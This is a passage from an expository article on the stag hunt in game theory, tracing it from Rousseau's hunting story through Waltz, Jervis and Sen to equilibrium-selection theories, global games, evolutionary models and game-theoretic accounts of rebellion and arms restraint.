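# The stag hunt as a model of why groups do not rebel and states do not attack

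## Rousseau's hunters and the game made from their story

The stag hunt is a game in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Each player can join a shared venture, which gives the best result if the others join too, or settle for a smaller gain that needs nobody's help. Joining alone gives the worst result, so each player has to judge whether the others will join. Economists often call it the assurance game, and some writers call it the trust dilemma. Political theorists have applied it to subjects who could overthrow a ruler together and to armed states that could leave each other in peace. More recent writers apply it to companies racing to build artificial intelligence. The name comes from a few lines about hunting that the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau published in 1755.

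### The passage in the Discourse on Inequality

The lines come from the second part of the *Discourse on Inequality*, where Rousseau imagines how people who had lived apart began to deal with one another. He supposes that experience had taught them that everyone pursues his own well-being, so they could recognize the rare occasions when a common interest made it sensible to count on help. They then formed a loose band that obliged nobody and broke up once the need had passed. These bands gave them a crude idea of mutual commitment, but it extended only to interests they could see at that moment, because they gave no thought even to the next day. Rousseau illustrates this with a deer hunt. The men all understood that each had to keep to his post, but if a hare ran past one of them, he went after it without scruple and, once he had it, "worried very little about making his companions lose theirs."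 Rousseau adds that such dealings needed hardly more language than crows or monkeys have.

Rousseau presents the hunt as conjecture, not history. In the opening pages of the work, titled *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of the Inequality of Mankind* in one English version, he sets the facts aside and calls his reasoning conditional and hypothetical, like the guesses physicists make about how the world formed. The hunt takes place after people have stopped living wholly alone and before they have huts, families or property.

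Rousseau's hunter deserts because the hare is in front of him and the deer is not, and not because he suspects that the others will leave. A hunter able to think ahead to the evening might have stayed. In the modern game, every player sees all the consequences and prefers the deer, but may still take the hare because he cannot be sure of the others. The timing also differs. Rousseau's hare appears by chance during the hunt and tempts one man, whereas the players of the game all choose at once, without seeing what the rest have chosen. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, the philosopher Skyrms (2004) lists other questions that Rousseau left open: how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everybody stays, and whether two hunters might go after the same hare.

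### How the story became a standard model

Much of the mistrust in the modern story comes from Kenneth Waltz, an American international relations theorist. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959) he retold the hunt with five hungry men. A fifth of the stag would satisfy each of them, but so would a hare, and one man grabs a hare that comes within reach. Waltz added a reason that Rousseau had not given, which is that if the man lets the hare go, his neighbour may leave his post to chase it, and the man will go hungry.

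As Clarkson (2025) recounts in *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism*, Waltz sorted explanations of war by where they locate its cause: in human nature, in the character of particular states, or in a system of states with no authority above them. He used Rousseau's hunters to illustrate the third kind. None of them wishes the others harm, but the hunt collapses because nobody can hold them to their agreement. Waltz ended the book by concluding that Rousseau had given, in outline, the final explanation of why states fight.

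Michael Williams, another scholar of international relations, objects to this use of Rousseau, arguing that the hunt belongs to an immature stage in humanity's development. Clarkson answers that Waltz took the hunt as one example of a tendency found throughout Rousseau's writings, and that other passages show it better. This is a fair defence of Waltz's reading, but it does little to help anyone who cites the hunting passage itself as the source of the modern game, because every player of the game has the foresight that Rousseau's hunters lack.

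Economists came to the same structure from the problem of saving. Amartya Sen wanted to know how much a society should save for later generations and what policy might achieve that. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, Sen (1967) compared two games, which Hammond (2008) restates in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. In what Sen called the isolation paradox, each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone contributed. This is the prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the assurance problem, contributing is a person's best choice if and only if everyone else contributes.

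The isolation paradox and the assurance problem need different remedies. In the isolation paradox, someone who is certain that all the others will contribute still has no selfish reason to do so, and only a penalty or a change of motive will get him to contribute. In the assurance problem, that certainty is enough. Hammond remarks that anyone who cares about the general good should want to turn the isolation paradox into the assurance problem.

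Robert Jervis revived the hunters' story in the study of war with a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make another less safe. He ranked the outcomes for a single hunter, and for a state choosing whether to disarm. The best is for everyone to stay and catch the stag, which stands for general disarmament. Next is chasing the hare while the others stay, then everyone chasing hares, and last, staying at one's post while someone else deserts. Game theorists were using "stag hunt" as the name for a class of games by the time of van Damme and Carlsson's *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993). Philosophers were slower to take it up. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, called the hunt "a story that became a game" and complained that his colleagues had given it little attention compared with the prisoner's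 dilemma. His 2004 book opens with an expanded version of the address.

### The payoffs and the equilibria

Four numbers define the two-player game. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, T what a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates, P what each gets when both defect, and S what a player gets by cooperating alone. In a stag hunt R > T ≥ P > S. Skyrms's example puts a share of the stag at 4, a hare at 3 and a failed stag hunt at 0, which gives one hunter these payoffs:

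| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **You hunt hare** | 3 (T) | 3 (P) |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only his own. Both hunting stag is one, because a hunter who switches to hare alone drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is another, because a hunter who switches to stag alone drops from 3 to 0. If one hunts each animal, either would gain by switching, so that combination is not an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each hunter picks stag at random with probability 3/4, and each expects 3 from either animal. This equilibrium is unstable, because if the hunters become even slightly more confident in each other, stag becomes the better choice for both, and if they become slightly less confident, hare does.

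The story has two versions, because T can either equal P or exceed it. In Skyrms's table a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so T equals P. In Jervis's ranking the deserter is better off if the others stay behind, so T is larger than P. Skyrms counts both as stag hunts, and this report does the same. R must exceed T in both versions, because if T were larger the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

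The third game that writers on conflict use is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers steer at each other and the one who swerves loses face. A crash is worse than losing face, so P, the result when neither gives way, ranks last.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibria without random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
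| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates and the other defects |

The middle columns matter most for politics. In a stag hunt, a player is more willing to take part when others are more likely to, and economists call such choices strategic complements. Choices in chicken are strategic substitutes, because a driver who expects the other to swerve will keep straight on. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a player defects whatever they expect the other to do.

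Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, and supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another. He allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. Two conditional cooperators can expect two and a half rounds at 2 each, a total of 5. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4.5, while the cooperator gets 1.5. Two constant defectors get 2.5 each. These totals have the order of a stag hunt, so repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium, though constant defection remains one too. If the chance of another round fell below one half, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

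### How sure a hunter has to be

Suppose a hunter puts the probability that the other will hunt stag at p. Hunting stag then brings him 4p on average and hunting hare brings 3, so stag is worth the risk once p reaches 3/4. This threshold is the critical belief, written p*. For any two-player stag hunt

p* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

A player loses P − S by cooperating with someone who defects, and R − T by defecting on someone who cooperates. The larger P − S is relative to R − T, the more confident he must be that the other player will cooperate before he does so himself. In Skyrms's repeated game, P − S is 1 and R − T is 0.5, so p* is 2/3.

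John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two standards for choosing among equilibria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, and in a stag hunt it is always joint cooperation. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. When a hare is worth 3, that player expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so hare hunting is risk-dominant, as it is whenever p* is above one half. In a stag hunt where a hare is worth only 1, p* falls to 1/4 and stag hunting is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The next section covers theories of why the safe equilibrium tends to win when the two standards disagree.

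The value of the hare depends on where the hunters live. Salter (2023), in *Anarchy, Scarcity, Nature*, argues that theorists have mistaken a mild and well-stocked forest for humanity's natural condition. Such a forest was not typical of Rousseau's Europe either, where the law kept most farmers and townspeople from hunting. In that forest, a deserter eats hare and the companions he let down find other food. Salter compares this with Inuit walrus hunts in the same century, where food was so scarce that ruining the hunt could kill everyone, and argues that desertion there would look insane. In terms of the formula, P is almost as low as S, so a hunter has almost nothing to lose by trusting the others and p* is close to zero. Scarcity can therefore make cooperation easier, though many theorists of international relations assume that it causes conflict.

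The hunters find it harder to cooperate as their group grows. *Strategic Game* (Chu, 2022) presents the textbook version for a group, in which the stag escapes if even one hunter turns aside. With ten hunters and the same payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, each needs a probability of at least 3/4 that all nine others will stay. If the others decide independently and each stays with probability q, then q⁹ must be at least 0.75, so q must be at least about 97 percent. If each is only 90 percent reliable, the chance that all nine stay is about 39 percent, so a sensible hunter goes after hares.

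| Hunters, all of whom must stay | How reliable each must be |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 100 | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% |

Skyrms quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can tell what the other intends and knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could never manage it.

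A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Schelling Choice is "Rabbit", not "Stag"*, works through a group of five in which a failed hunt costs something. Each stag hunter spends 5 units of effort and gets back 10 if all five stay, while a rabbit costs 1 and yields 3. The net payoffs are 5 for the stag, 2 for the rabbit and a loss of 5 for anyone left holding a broken formation. On these figures a hunter needs a 70 percent chance that all four companions will stay, or about 91 percent for each. The post's conclusion is that people who have agreed on nothing should expect rabbit of each other. (A "Schelling choice" is a focal point, the option people settle on because they expect others to settle on it.)

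These thresholds are so high partly because a single desertion ruins the hunt. If ten hunters could spare one man, each would need to be only about 89 percent reliable. The thresholds also assume that each hunter decides independently. Hunters who watch one another, or who have all heard the same rumour, tend to stay or leave together, so their group can succeed with less reliable members. Crowds and governments seldom need everyone, and their members seldom decide in isolation, so the table describes a severe case.

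### Joint attack and joint restraint

Skyrms treats any change to the social contract, the terms on which people live together, as a stag hunt. Each person can put effort into the new arrangement or leave things alone. If enough people make the effort, they all gain, but leaving things alone carries no risk. If a ruler with police upholds the existing arrangement, the stag hunt becomes a model of rebellion. Waltz and Jervis used the hunt in nearly the opposite way, because in their version laying down arms is the act that is worthwhile only if others do it too.

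| | Joint attack | Joint restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Subjects of a ruler | Armed rivals |
| The "stag" | Rebelling together | Holding back together |
| The "hare" | Staying at home | Arming or striking first |
| Fate of a lone cooperator | Prison or death | Defeat by an armed rival |
| If coordination fails | The ruler stays | An arms race or war |

The same game describes revolt among subjects and peace between rival states, so a change that helps the players coordinate threatens order in the first case and protects it in the second. Greater trust brings subjects closer to the confidence at which revolt is worth the risk, and it makes rival states more willing to refrain from attacking. An announcement can bring all the players to the necessary confidence together if everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it. A ruler therefore has good reason to stop people from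 making such an announcement in public, and two rival governments have good reason to arrange one.

The payoff to the lone cooperator works in the same way. With the hunters' numbers, two would-be rebels each get 4 for success, 3 for staying at home and 0 for rebelling alone. A subject who is 80 percent sure of his partner will act, since p* is 75 percent. If the ruler makes the punishment harsh enough to lower the lone rebel's payoff to −5, p* rises to 8/9, about 89 percent, and the same subject stays at home, even though he likes the ruler no better and trusts his partner just as much. Two armed rivals with the same starting numbers, each 60 percent sure of the other, will both arm. A peacemaker could change this with fortifications or early warning. If these raised the payoff of being caught off guard from 0 to 2, p* would fall to one half and both rivals would hold back.

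The joint-attack and joint-restraint versions also differ in who bears the loss. When hunting the stag is said to be best for everyone, "everyone" means the hunters. In the joint-attack version, the stag is a person or regime outside the game, and R does not include its losses, whether the players are conspirators against a decent government or victims of a cruel one. In the joint-restraint version, the possible victims are the players themselves.

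Both versions assume that R is greater than T, which is often doubtful in politics. A government that would rather seize a defenceless neighbour than live beside it in peace is in a prisoner's dilemma, where no amount of trust will restrain it. So is a subject who wants the ruler gone but would rather let others take the risk, if they can succeed without his help. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, went further and argued that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are both usually inadequate models of conflict between states. It called for better models of how parties with no authority above them can enforce an agreement.

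## Theories of which equilibrium players reach

In a stag hunt, joint stag hunting and joint hare hunting are both stable, so an observer cannot predict from the payoffs alone whether a group will revolt or whether states will enter an arms race. Game theorists had developed stricter tests to weed out implausible equilibria, but these rule out neither outcome. In either equilibrium a player who switches alone is strictly worse off, and, as van Damme and Carlsson point out, any equilibrium with that property passes all of the tests. Both outcomes pass whether a hare is worth 1 or 3, even though one would expect hunters to give up on the stag more readily when hares are worth more.

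### Payoff dominance against risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), tried to identify a single solution for every game using only its mathematical structure. They compare the risks of two equilibria in a two-player game by calculating what each player would lose by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium, then multiplying the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hunter who switches to hare while the other hunts stag loses 1, and a hunter who switches to stag while the other hunts hare loses 3. The products are 1 for stag hunting and 9 for hare hunting, so hare hunting is again risk-dominant.

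The same rule covers hunters whose payoffs differ. Suppose the second hunter is a poor shot, so hunting hares is worth only 0.5 to him. He loses 3.5 by abandoning the stag and 0.5 by abandoning the hares, so the products are 3.5 for stag and 1.5 for hare. Stag hunting is now risk-dominant. The first hunter still needs to be 75 percent sure that his partner will hunt stag, but he has good reason to trust him, because the partner needs to be only 12.5 percent sure of the first hunter.

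Harsanyi and Selten derived the rule from a few conditions, including that only the players' best replies should matter. Suppose each hunter receives a bonus of 5 whenever the other hunts hare. The bonus does not depend on his own choice, so the critical belief is still 3/4 and hare hunting is still risk-dominant. But two hare hunters now get 8 each, twice what two stag hunters get, so hare hunting is also payoff-dominant. Payoff dominance therefore depends partly on benefits that players give each other but that give neither a reason to choose differently.

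When the two standards disagreed, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, so they recommended the stag in the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. They assumed that rational players could count on each other to see their common interest. An argument from Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining supports them: the hunters know they would agree to hunt stag if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson answer that this argument nearly assumes the collective rationality it is meant to explain. Their example is a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both people do best if both accept, but accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90 percent sure that the stranger will accept too. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even after talking with the stranger.

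Harsanyi later changed his mind and gave risk dominance priority over payoff dominance. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and used these measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium was to emerge.

### How a small doubt spreads

Harsanyi and Selten had to assume how uncertain players form expectations. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derived risk dominance from the players' information. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a wide range, and each player observes them with a small private error.

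Their paper on stag hunts applies the idea to the number of hares in the forest. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 and a failed stag hunt 0, as before, but the value of a hare changes from day to day. Each of two hunters estimates that day's value, with an error of up to half a unit in either direction. Before they make their estimates, every value in a wide range is equally likely, and their errors are independent.

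On some days a hunter's choice doesn't depend on what his partner does. He hunts hares if he estimates a hare's value at more than 4, and stag if he estimates it at less than 0, because catching hares then takes more effort than they are worth.

A hunter whose estimate is 3.6 would hunt stag and get 4 if he were sure of his partner. But there is an 18 percent chance that the partner's estimate is above 4, in which case the partner will certainly hunt hare. Hunting stag is therefore worth at most 82 percent of 4, or about 3.3, so the first hunter hunts hare too. The same is true of every estimate above 3.5. Both hunters can work this out, so 3.5 replaces 4 as the level above which everyone hunts hare. A hunter whose estimate is 3.3 must then worry that his partner's is above 3.5, and the reasoning repeats. The same reasoning, applied from the lowest estimates upward, shows that hunters with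 low estimates will hunt stag.

| Rounds of reasoning | Certain to hunt hare above | Certain to hunt stag below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.70 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 1.45 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |

By the third round the upper boundary has fallen below 3, the value of a hare in the original game, so two hunters with estimates of 3 both go after hares. The boundaries meet at 2 because a hunter whose estimate is exactly on the dividing line thinks his partner's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it. Hunting stag then brings him half of 4, or 2, on average, so he is indifferent only if a hare is also worth 2. The test for risk dominance assumes the same even odds, but here they follow from the hunters' information.

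More accurate estimates slow the process without changing where it ends. If the errors never exceed a twentieth of a unit, the first round lowers the upper boundary only to 3.92, but the boundaries still meet at 2. Carlsson and van Damme proved more generally that in games with two players and two choices, players who rule out bad strategies in this way must end up with the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero. The outcome is often wasteful. When a hare is worth between 2 and 4, the hunters go after hares even though they would do better with the stag. Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, makes the same point about an investment game with this structure.

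Such small errors matter because they destroy common knowledge. Two hunters with estimates of 3 each know that a hare is worth at most 3.5 and that the stag would be better for both. But neither can be sure the other knows this, because the other's estimate could be as high as 4, and someone with that estimate would think a hare might be worth 4.5. Smaller errors create a similar doubt further along the chain of beliefs about beliefs. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) extended the argument to games with more than two choices. It compared how confident a player must be before following an equilibrium is worthwhile with a measure of how far doubts can spread through the players' beliefs about one another. If the required confidence is below that measure, the players must end up in that equilibrium.

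Morris and Shin (2000) argue in *Global Games* that hunters don't need to follow the whole chain of reasoning, which few carry through five rounds. In the symmetric games they study, a player who treats every possible level of participation as equally likely, and does what is best on that assumption, makes the same choice as one who follows the whole chain. They also mention that van Damme connected this "grain of doubt" with Schelling's 1960 analysis of surprise attack.

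The result depends on the information being private. If the hunters heard a single exact report on the hares, and each knew that the other had heard it, common knowledge would return and so would both equilibria. A less exact public report still has more influence than its accuracy warrants. Levin describes a model by Morris and Shin in which people try to match both an unknown fact and each other's actions. If they care equally about the two, and have a private and a public report of equal accuracy, they give the public report half the weight when they estimate the fact and two thirds when they act. They give it extra weight when they act because they know that everyone else has heard it too.

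Whether the hunters are uncertain about the same thing also matters. Van Damme and Carlsson consider a different disturbance, closer to Rousseau's story, in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare too good to pass up. Suppose an ordinary day away from the hunt is worth 3, and the irresistible hare more than 4. Two hunters can then sustain an equilibrium in which each stays at his post unless such a hare appears, as long as each hunter's chance of meeting one is at most 25 percent. For ten hunters who are all needed, the limit is about 3 percent. A hunter who sees no such hare learns nothing about what the others have seen, so doubt does not spread. Van Damme and Carlsson do not think theory can decide which kind of disturbance is right, because that depends on the situation. Shared uncertainty seems closer to the position of would-be rebels judging the strength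 of the same police force, while independent disturbances fit conspirators who may each have a private reason to drop out.

### More than two hunters

With two hunters, the theories of Harsanyi and Selten, Carlsson and van Damme, and the German economist Werner Güth all select the stag when a hare is worth less than half of a hunter's share of it. With three or more hunters, their thresholds differ. The table shows the highest value of a hare, as a fraction of a share of the stag, at which each theory still selects the stag. These values come from applying van Damme and Carlsson's formulas to a hunt that fails if anybody leaves.

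| Theory | 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 10 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth: compare the products of the losses from leaving | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harsanyi and Selten: risk dominance | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Carlsson and van Damme: private errors | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Güth and Kalkofen: each companion is as likely to leave as to stay | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

The theories differ in how much each hunter expects his companions to act alike. Güth's rule assumes they all make the same choice, so the size of the group makes no difference. His earlier theory with Brigitte Kalkofen assumes that each companion in effect tosses his own coin, which gives a group of ten almost no chance. In the global game, a hunter on the dividing line between choosing the stag and the hare thinks that any number of companions from none to nine is equally likely to stay, which gives the hunt a one in ten chance.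 If five of the ten were enough to catch the stag, this chance would rise to six in ten, and the hunters would choose the stag even if a hare were worth slightly more than half a share. Models of revolt apply the same reasoning to a whole population, and there too the number of people needed matters a great deal.

David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner extended the global-game result to any number of players and choices, provided that the choices are strategic complements. Small private errors still leave only one outcome, but that outcome can depend on the exact form of the errors. It is guaranteed to be the risk-dominant one only in the game with two players and two choices.

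### Rare mistakes in a population

Other theories do not assume that players follow long chains of reasoning. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long-Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), and Peyton Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), study players who respond to what others have recently done and occasionally make a mistake. Mistakes can move the population from one equilibrium to the other, and these theorists ask which equilibrium it is in most of the time when mistakes are rare. Young calls such an equilibrium stochastically stable.

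Suppose twenty hunters meet at random, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. In each round, every hunter chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round, except that one time in a hundred he does the opposite. If all are hunting stag and five switch by mistake in the same round, the other fifteen find that fewer than three quarters of their companions hunted stag. They switch to hare, and soon everyone hunts hare. A return to stag would require sixteen hare hunters to switch at once. Five or more mistakes in one round happen about once in 700,000 rounds, but sixteen practically never happen, so the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

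In a game with two players and two choices, rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. Global games predict the same equilibrium from quite different assumptions about how people think. This agreement is the best theoretical reason to expect the safe equilibrium.

However, the argument from mistakes is a weak guide to what any particular group will do, because the group may never reach the long-run outcome. With a hundred hunters instead of twenty, twenty-five would have to err at the same time to end stag hunting, which would take about 10²⁷ rounds at the same error rate. Over any period that matters, such a group keeps whatever custom it started with.

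How people learn also affects which equilibrium they reach. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* compares two kinds of learning in a family of stag hunts with more choices than the standard game. It reports that groups that learn culturally, by copying what succeeds among their members, settle on cooperation more often than groups in which each person forms beliefs about the others and acts on those beliefs.

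### Neighbours, signals and partners

Skyrms took the results on rare mistakes as bad news about the social contract, because they explain how cooperation collapses but not how it begins. He also noted that people in experiments do hunt stag, despite the risk. Across his 2001 address and 2004 book, he explored three features of real groups that models of random meetings leave out: people deal mostly with their neighbours, they send signals, and they choose their partners.

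Players who deal only with their neighbours move to hunting hare much faster than players who mix at random. Glenn Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) places the players in a circle. A player with one neighbour who hunts stag and one who hunts hare expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so he hunts hare. If two adjacent stag hunters switch to hare by mistake, their neighbours therefore switch too, and the change spreads around the circle. As with random mixing, the population spends most of its time hunting hare.

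Cooperation has a much better chance with a central figure than it has in the circle. Skyrms imagines a Huntsman who deals with everyone in the group, while the others deal only with him, and who reconsiders his choice much less often than they do. If he switches to stag by chance when everybody is hunting hare, the rest will probably follow within two rounds. If he later switches back, they will probably follow him again. Cooperation therefore depends on one person's mistakes, and over the long run the group spends about half its time hunting stag and half hunting hare.

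Skyrms's account of signals draws on the economist Arthur Robson's idea of the secret handshake. Suppose everyone hunts hare and nobody uses a certain gesture. A few newcomers make the gesture, then hunt stag with anyone who returns it and hare with anyone who doesn't. They get 3 with the old population, as everyone does, and 4 with each other, so their numbers grow. A population of hare hunters is therefore unstable if an unused signal is available.

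If stag hunters use a gesture to recognize each other, an impostor could make the gesture and then hunt hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, impostors do better than the people they deceive, so the gesture loses its value. In the stag hunt, an impostor gets only 3, while a sincere stag hunter averages more than 3 as long as over three quarters of those who make the gesture are sincere. More simply, the method can fail if hare hunters already use every available gesture.

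Skyrms got his most hopeful result, in work with the mathematician Robin Pemantle, by letting people choose their partners. Everyone starts by meeting at random, then becomes more likely to seek out a partner in proportion to the payoff from their past meetings. Stag hunters learn to find each other, and hare hunters also end up together, though they do not care whom they meet. The stag hunters then do better, and if people now and then copy whoever is most successful, stag hunting gradually takes over, provided that partnerships change quickly compared with strategies. If partnerships hardly change, the whole group will most likely end up hunting hare. At speeds in between, either strategy can win, depending partly on early luck. If people respond to the last partner they met instead of copying the most successful, the group splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never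 meet. The model fits conspirators, who can choose one another, better than neighbouring states, which cannot.

Some recent models produce cooperation by changing what the players value. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) let each player value the other's payoff as well as his own. If both hunters give the other's payoff a weight of a and their own a weight of 1 − a, the critical belief in the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 falls from 3/4 to 3/4 × (1 − a). Hunting stag is then risk-dominant when a exceeds one third. Salahshour and Couzin find that this concern can evolve among players who start out selfish, but they assume that each player can see how much the other cares, which is a strong assumption for strangers or enemies.

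Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, argue that people with limited powers of reasoning reach cooperation more reliably than fully rational ones. Their players imagine trying each action once and pick the one that turns out better. But Bairagya and Chakraborty also assume that people would rather be cheated than cheat, so that a deserter ends up worse off than the person he deserts. This assumption puts the critical belief below one half, which makes cooperation risk-dominant even without limited reasoning.

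### Aumann's objection to promises

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that even if hunters can promise each other to hunt stag, the promise may be worthless. He gave this game as his example. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
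| **You defect** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose a cautious player has decided to defect. He gets 8 if the other player cooperates and 7 if the other defects, so he wants the other to cooperate and will promise to cooperate too. A player who means to cooperate will make the same promise, so Aumann concluded that their agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do." The critical belief in this game is 7/8, so a listener who was not already nearly certain that the other would cooperate has no reason to switch to cooperating.

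In 1996, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still bring about cooperation. A player who promises to cooperate and expects to be believed gets 9 by keeping his promise and 8 by breaking it. He has a reason to break it only if he doubts that it will persuade the other player. If both players believe promises, neither has a reason to stop, so believing them is as stable as ignoring them. The case for belief is stronger if the speaker talks before he has decided what to do, because he can then choose his action expecting the other player to trust him. If he has already decided to defect, he makes the promise only to get 8 instead of 7. In *Pre-play Communications and Credibility*, Gary Charness tested Aumann's conjecture on paid subjects, with only one player sending messages.

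How much a listener can trust a promise to cooperate depends largely on whether T, the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, is greater than P, the payoff when both defect. Suppose some speakers are so cautious that they will defect whatever happens. In Aumann's game T is greater than P, so these speakers want the listener to cooperate and all promise to cooperate themselves. If they make up more than one speaker in eight, a sensible listener ignores the promise. Subtracting 1.5 from both payoffs that a player can get when the other cooperates makes joint cooperation pay 7.5 and defecting on a cooperator pay 6.5. Nobody's best reply changes, and the critical belief is still 7/8. But T is now less than P, which puts the game just outside the definition of a stag hunt, and a cautious speaker would rather the other player defected too. He therefore has an incentive to say that he will defect,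 and a promise to cooperate becomes believable however many cautious speakers there are. Where T equals P, as in the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, he gains nothing by lying, so a slight dislike of lying is enough to keep him honest.

The critical belief therefore cannot show whether talk will help. A government that intends to arm usually prefers an unarmed rival, so Aumann's objection applies fully to its promises of restraint. It applies equally to a call to revolt from someone who plans to stay at home and hopes that others will bring down the ruler. But if a failed revolt would bring reprisals on the whole town, someone who planned to stay at home would want his neighbours to stay at home too, so they would have more reason to believe him if he said he would join.

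## Models of rebellion: why subjects do not act together

The stag hunt is the wrong model of rebellion if each subject would rather leave the fighting to others. The American economist Gordon Tullock developed a theory of revolution in which subjects have this preference.

### Tullock's free rider

Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, compared what a person can expect from joining a revolt with what he can expect from staying out. Better government is a public good, so everyone enjoys it if the revolt succeeds, including people who took no part. It is a reason for a person to join only to the extent that his joining makes success more likely. Suppose a freer country is worth 1,000 days' wages to a labourer, and one more rebel raises the chance of success by one in a million. His expected gain from the public good by joining is then a thousandth of a day's wages, and almost any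 risk of prison outweighs that.

Tullock therefore dropped the public good from the calculation. In simplified form, this leaves a gain from joining of

L × reward − (1 − L) × punishment − expected injury + entertainment,

where L is the probability that the revolt succeeds. The reward is something that only participants get, such as a post in the new government, and the punishment is what the old government does to them if they fail. Tullock included entertainment because some people enjoy a revolt. He concluded that the public benefits of a revolution have little influence on who takes part, and so little influence on who wins.

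If participants get no reward and no enjoyment, staying at home is best whatever the others do, and the revolt is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. But the chance of success, L, depends on how many people join. Once there is a private reward, joining becomes more attractive as others join, so Tullock's formula can describe a stag hunt. With a reward of 2, a punishment of 3 and the last two terms left out, joining is worthwhile if the revolt has at least a 60 percent chance of success.

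Apolte, in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, rebuilds the theory along these lines, with perceptions that reinforce one another within a group of potential rebels. He recovers all of Tullock's central findings, including that a people's deprivation does not predict whether it will overthrow its rulers. He also finds that Tullock did not consider that a revolution can be the unintended result of actions that require little sacrifice.

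For a rebellion to be a stag hunt, then, a subject who is sure that the others will rebel must do better by joining them. This can happen if the victors reserve land and offices for those who fought, if they punish bystanders, or if the subject would be ashamed to face the neighbours after staying home. It can also happen if the conspiracy is so small that it would fail without the subject. A crowd of a hundred thousand may reduce each marcher's risk of arrest to almost nothing, so that a very small private gain is enough reason to march, but someone who gains nothing from marching still has no reason to go.

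A rebellion also needs someone to go first. *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion* separates this first-mover problem from the problem of getting people to take part, and describes how eighteenth-century merchant sailors dealt with both when they planned a mutiny. They signed their names in a circle, so that a captain who found the document could not tell who had signed first. The document was also evidence against everyone who signed it, which made it much less safe for them to stay out of the mutiny.

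### A ruler facing two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) used a coordination problem to explain why some rulers respect their subjects' rights and others do not. A ruler faces two groups of citizens, A and B, and needs the support of at least one to stay in power. He moves first and can transgress against neither group, one or both, for example by seizing their property. Each group then either acquiesces or challenges him, without knowing what the other will do. If both challenge, he loses power and the transgression fails. If only one does, he keeps what he took, and the challenger ends up worse off than if it had acquiesced.

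Some illustrative numbers show how the groups' choices depend on his. Let each group start with 8, let a successful transgression take 3 from its victim, and let a challenge cost 1. If the ruler moves against both groups, they face this game, with A's payoff first:

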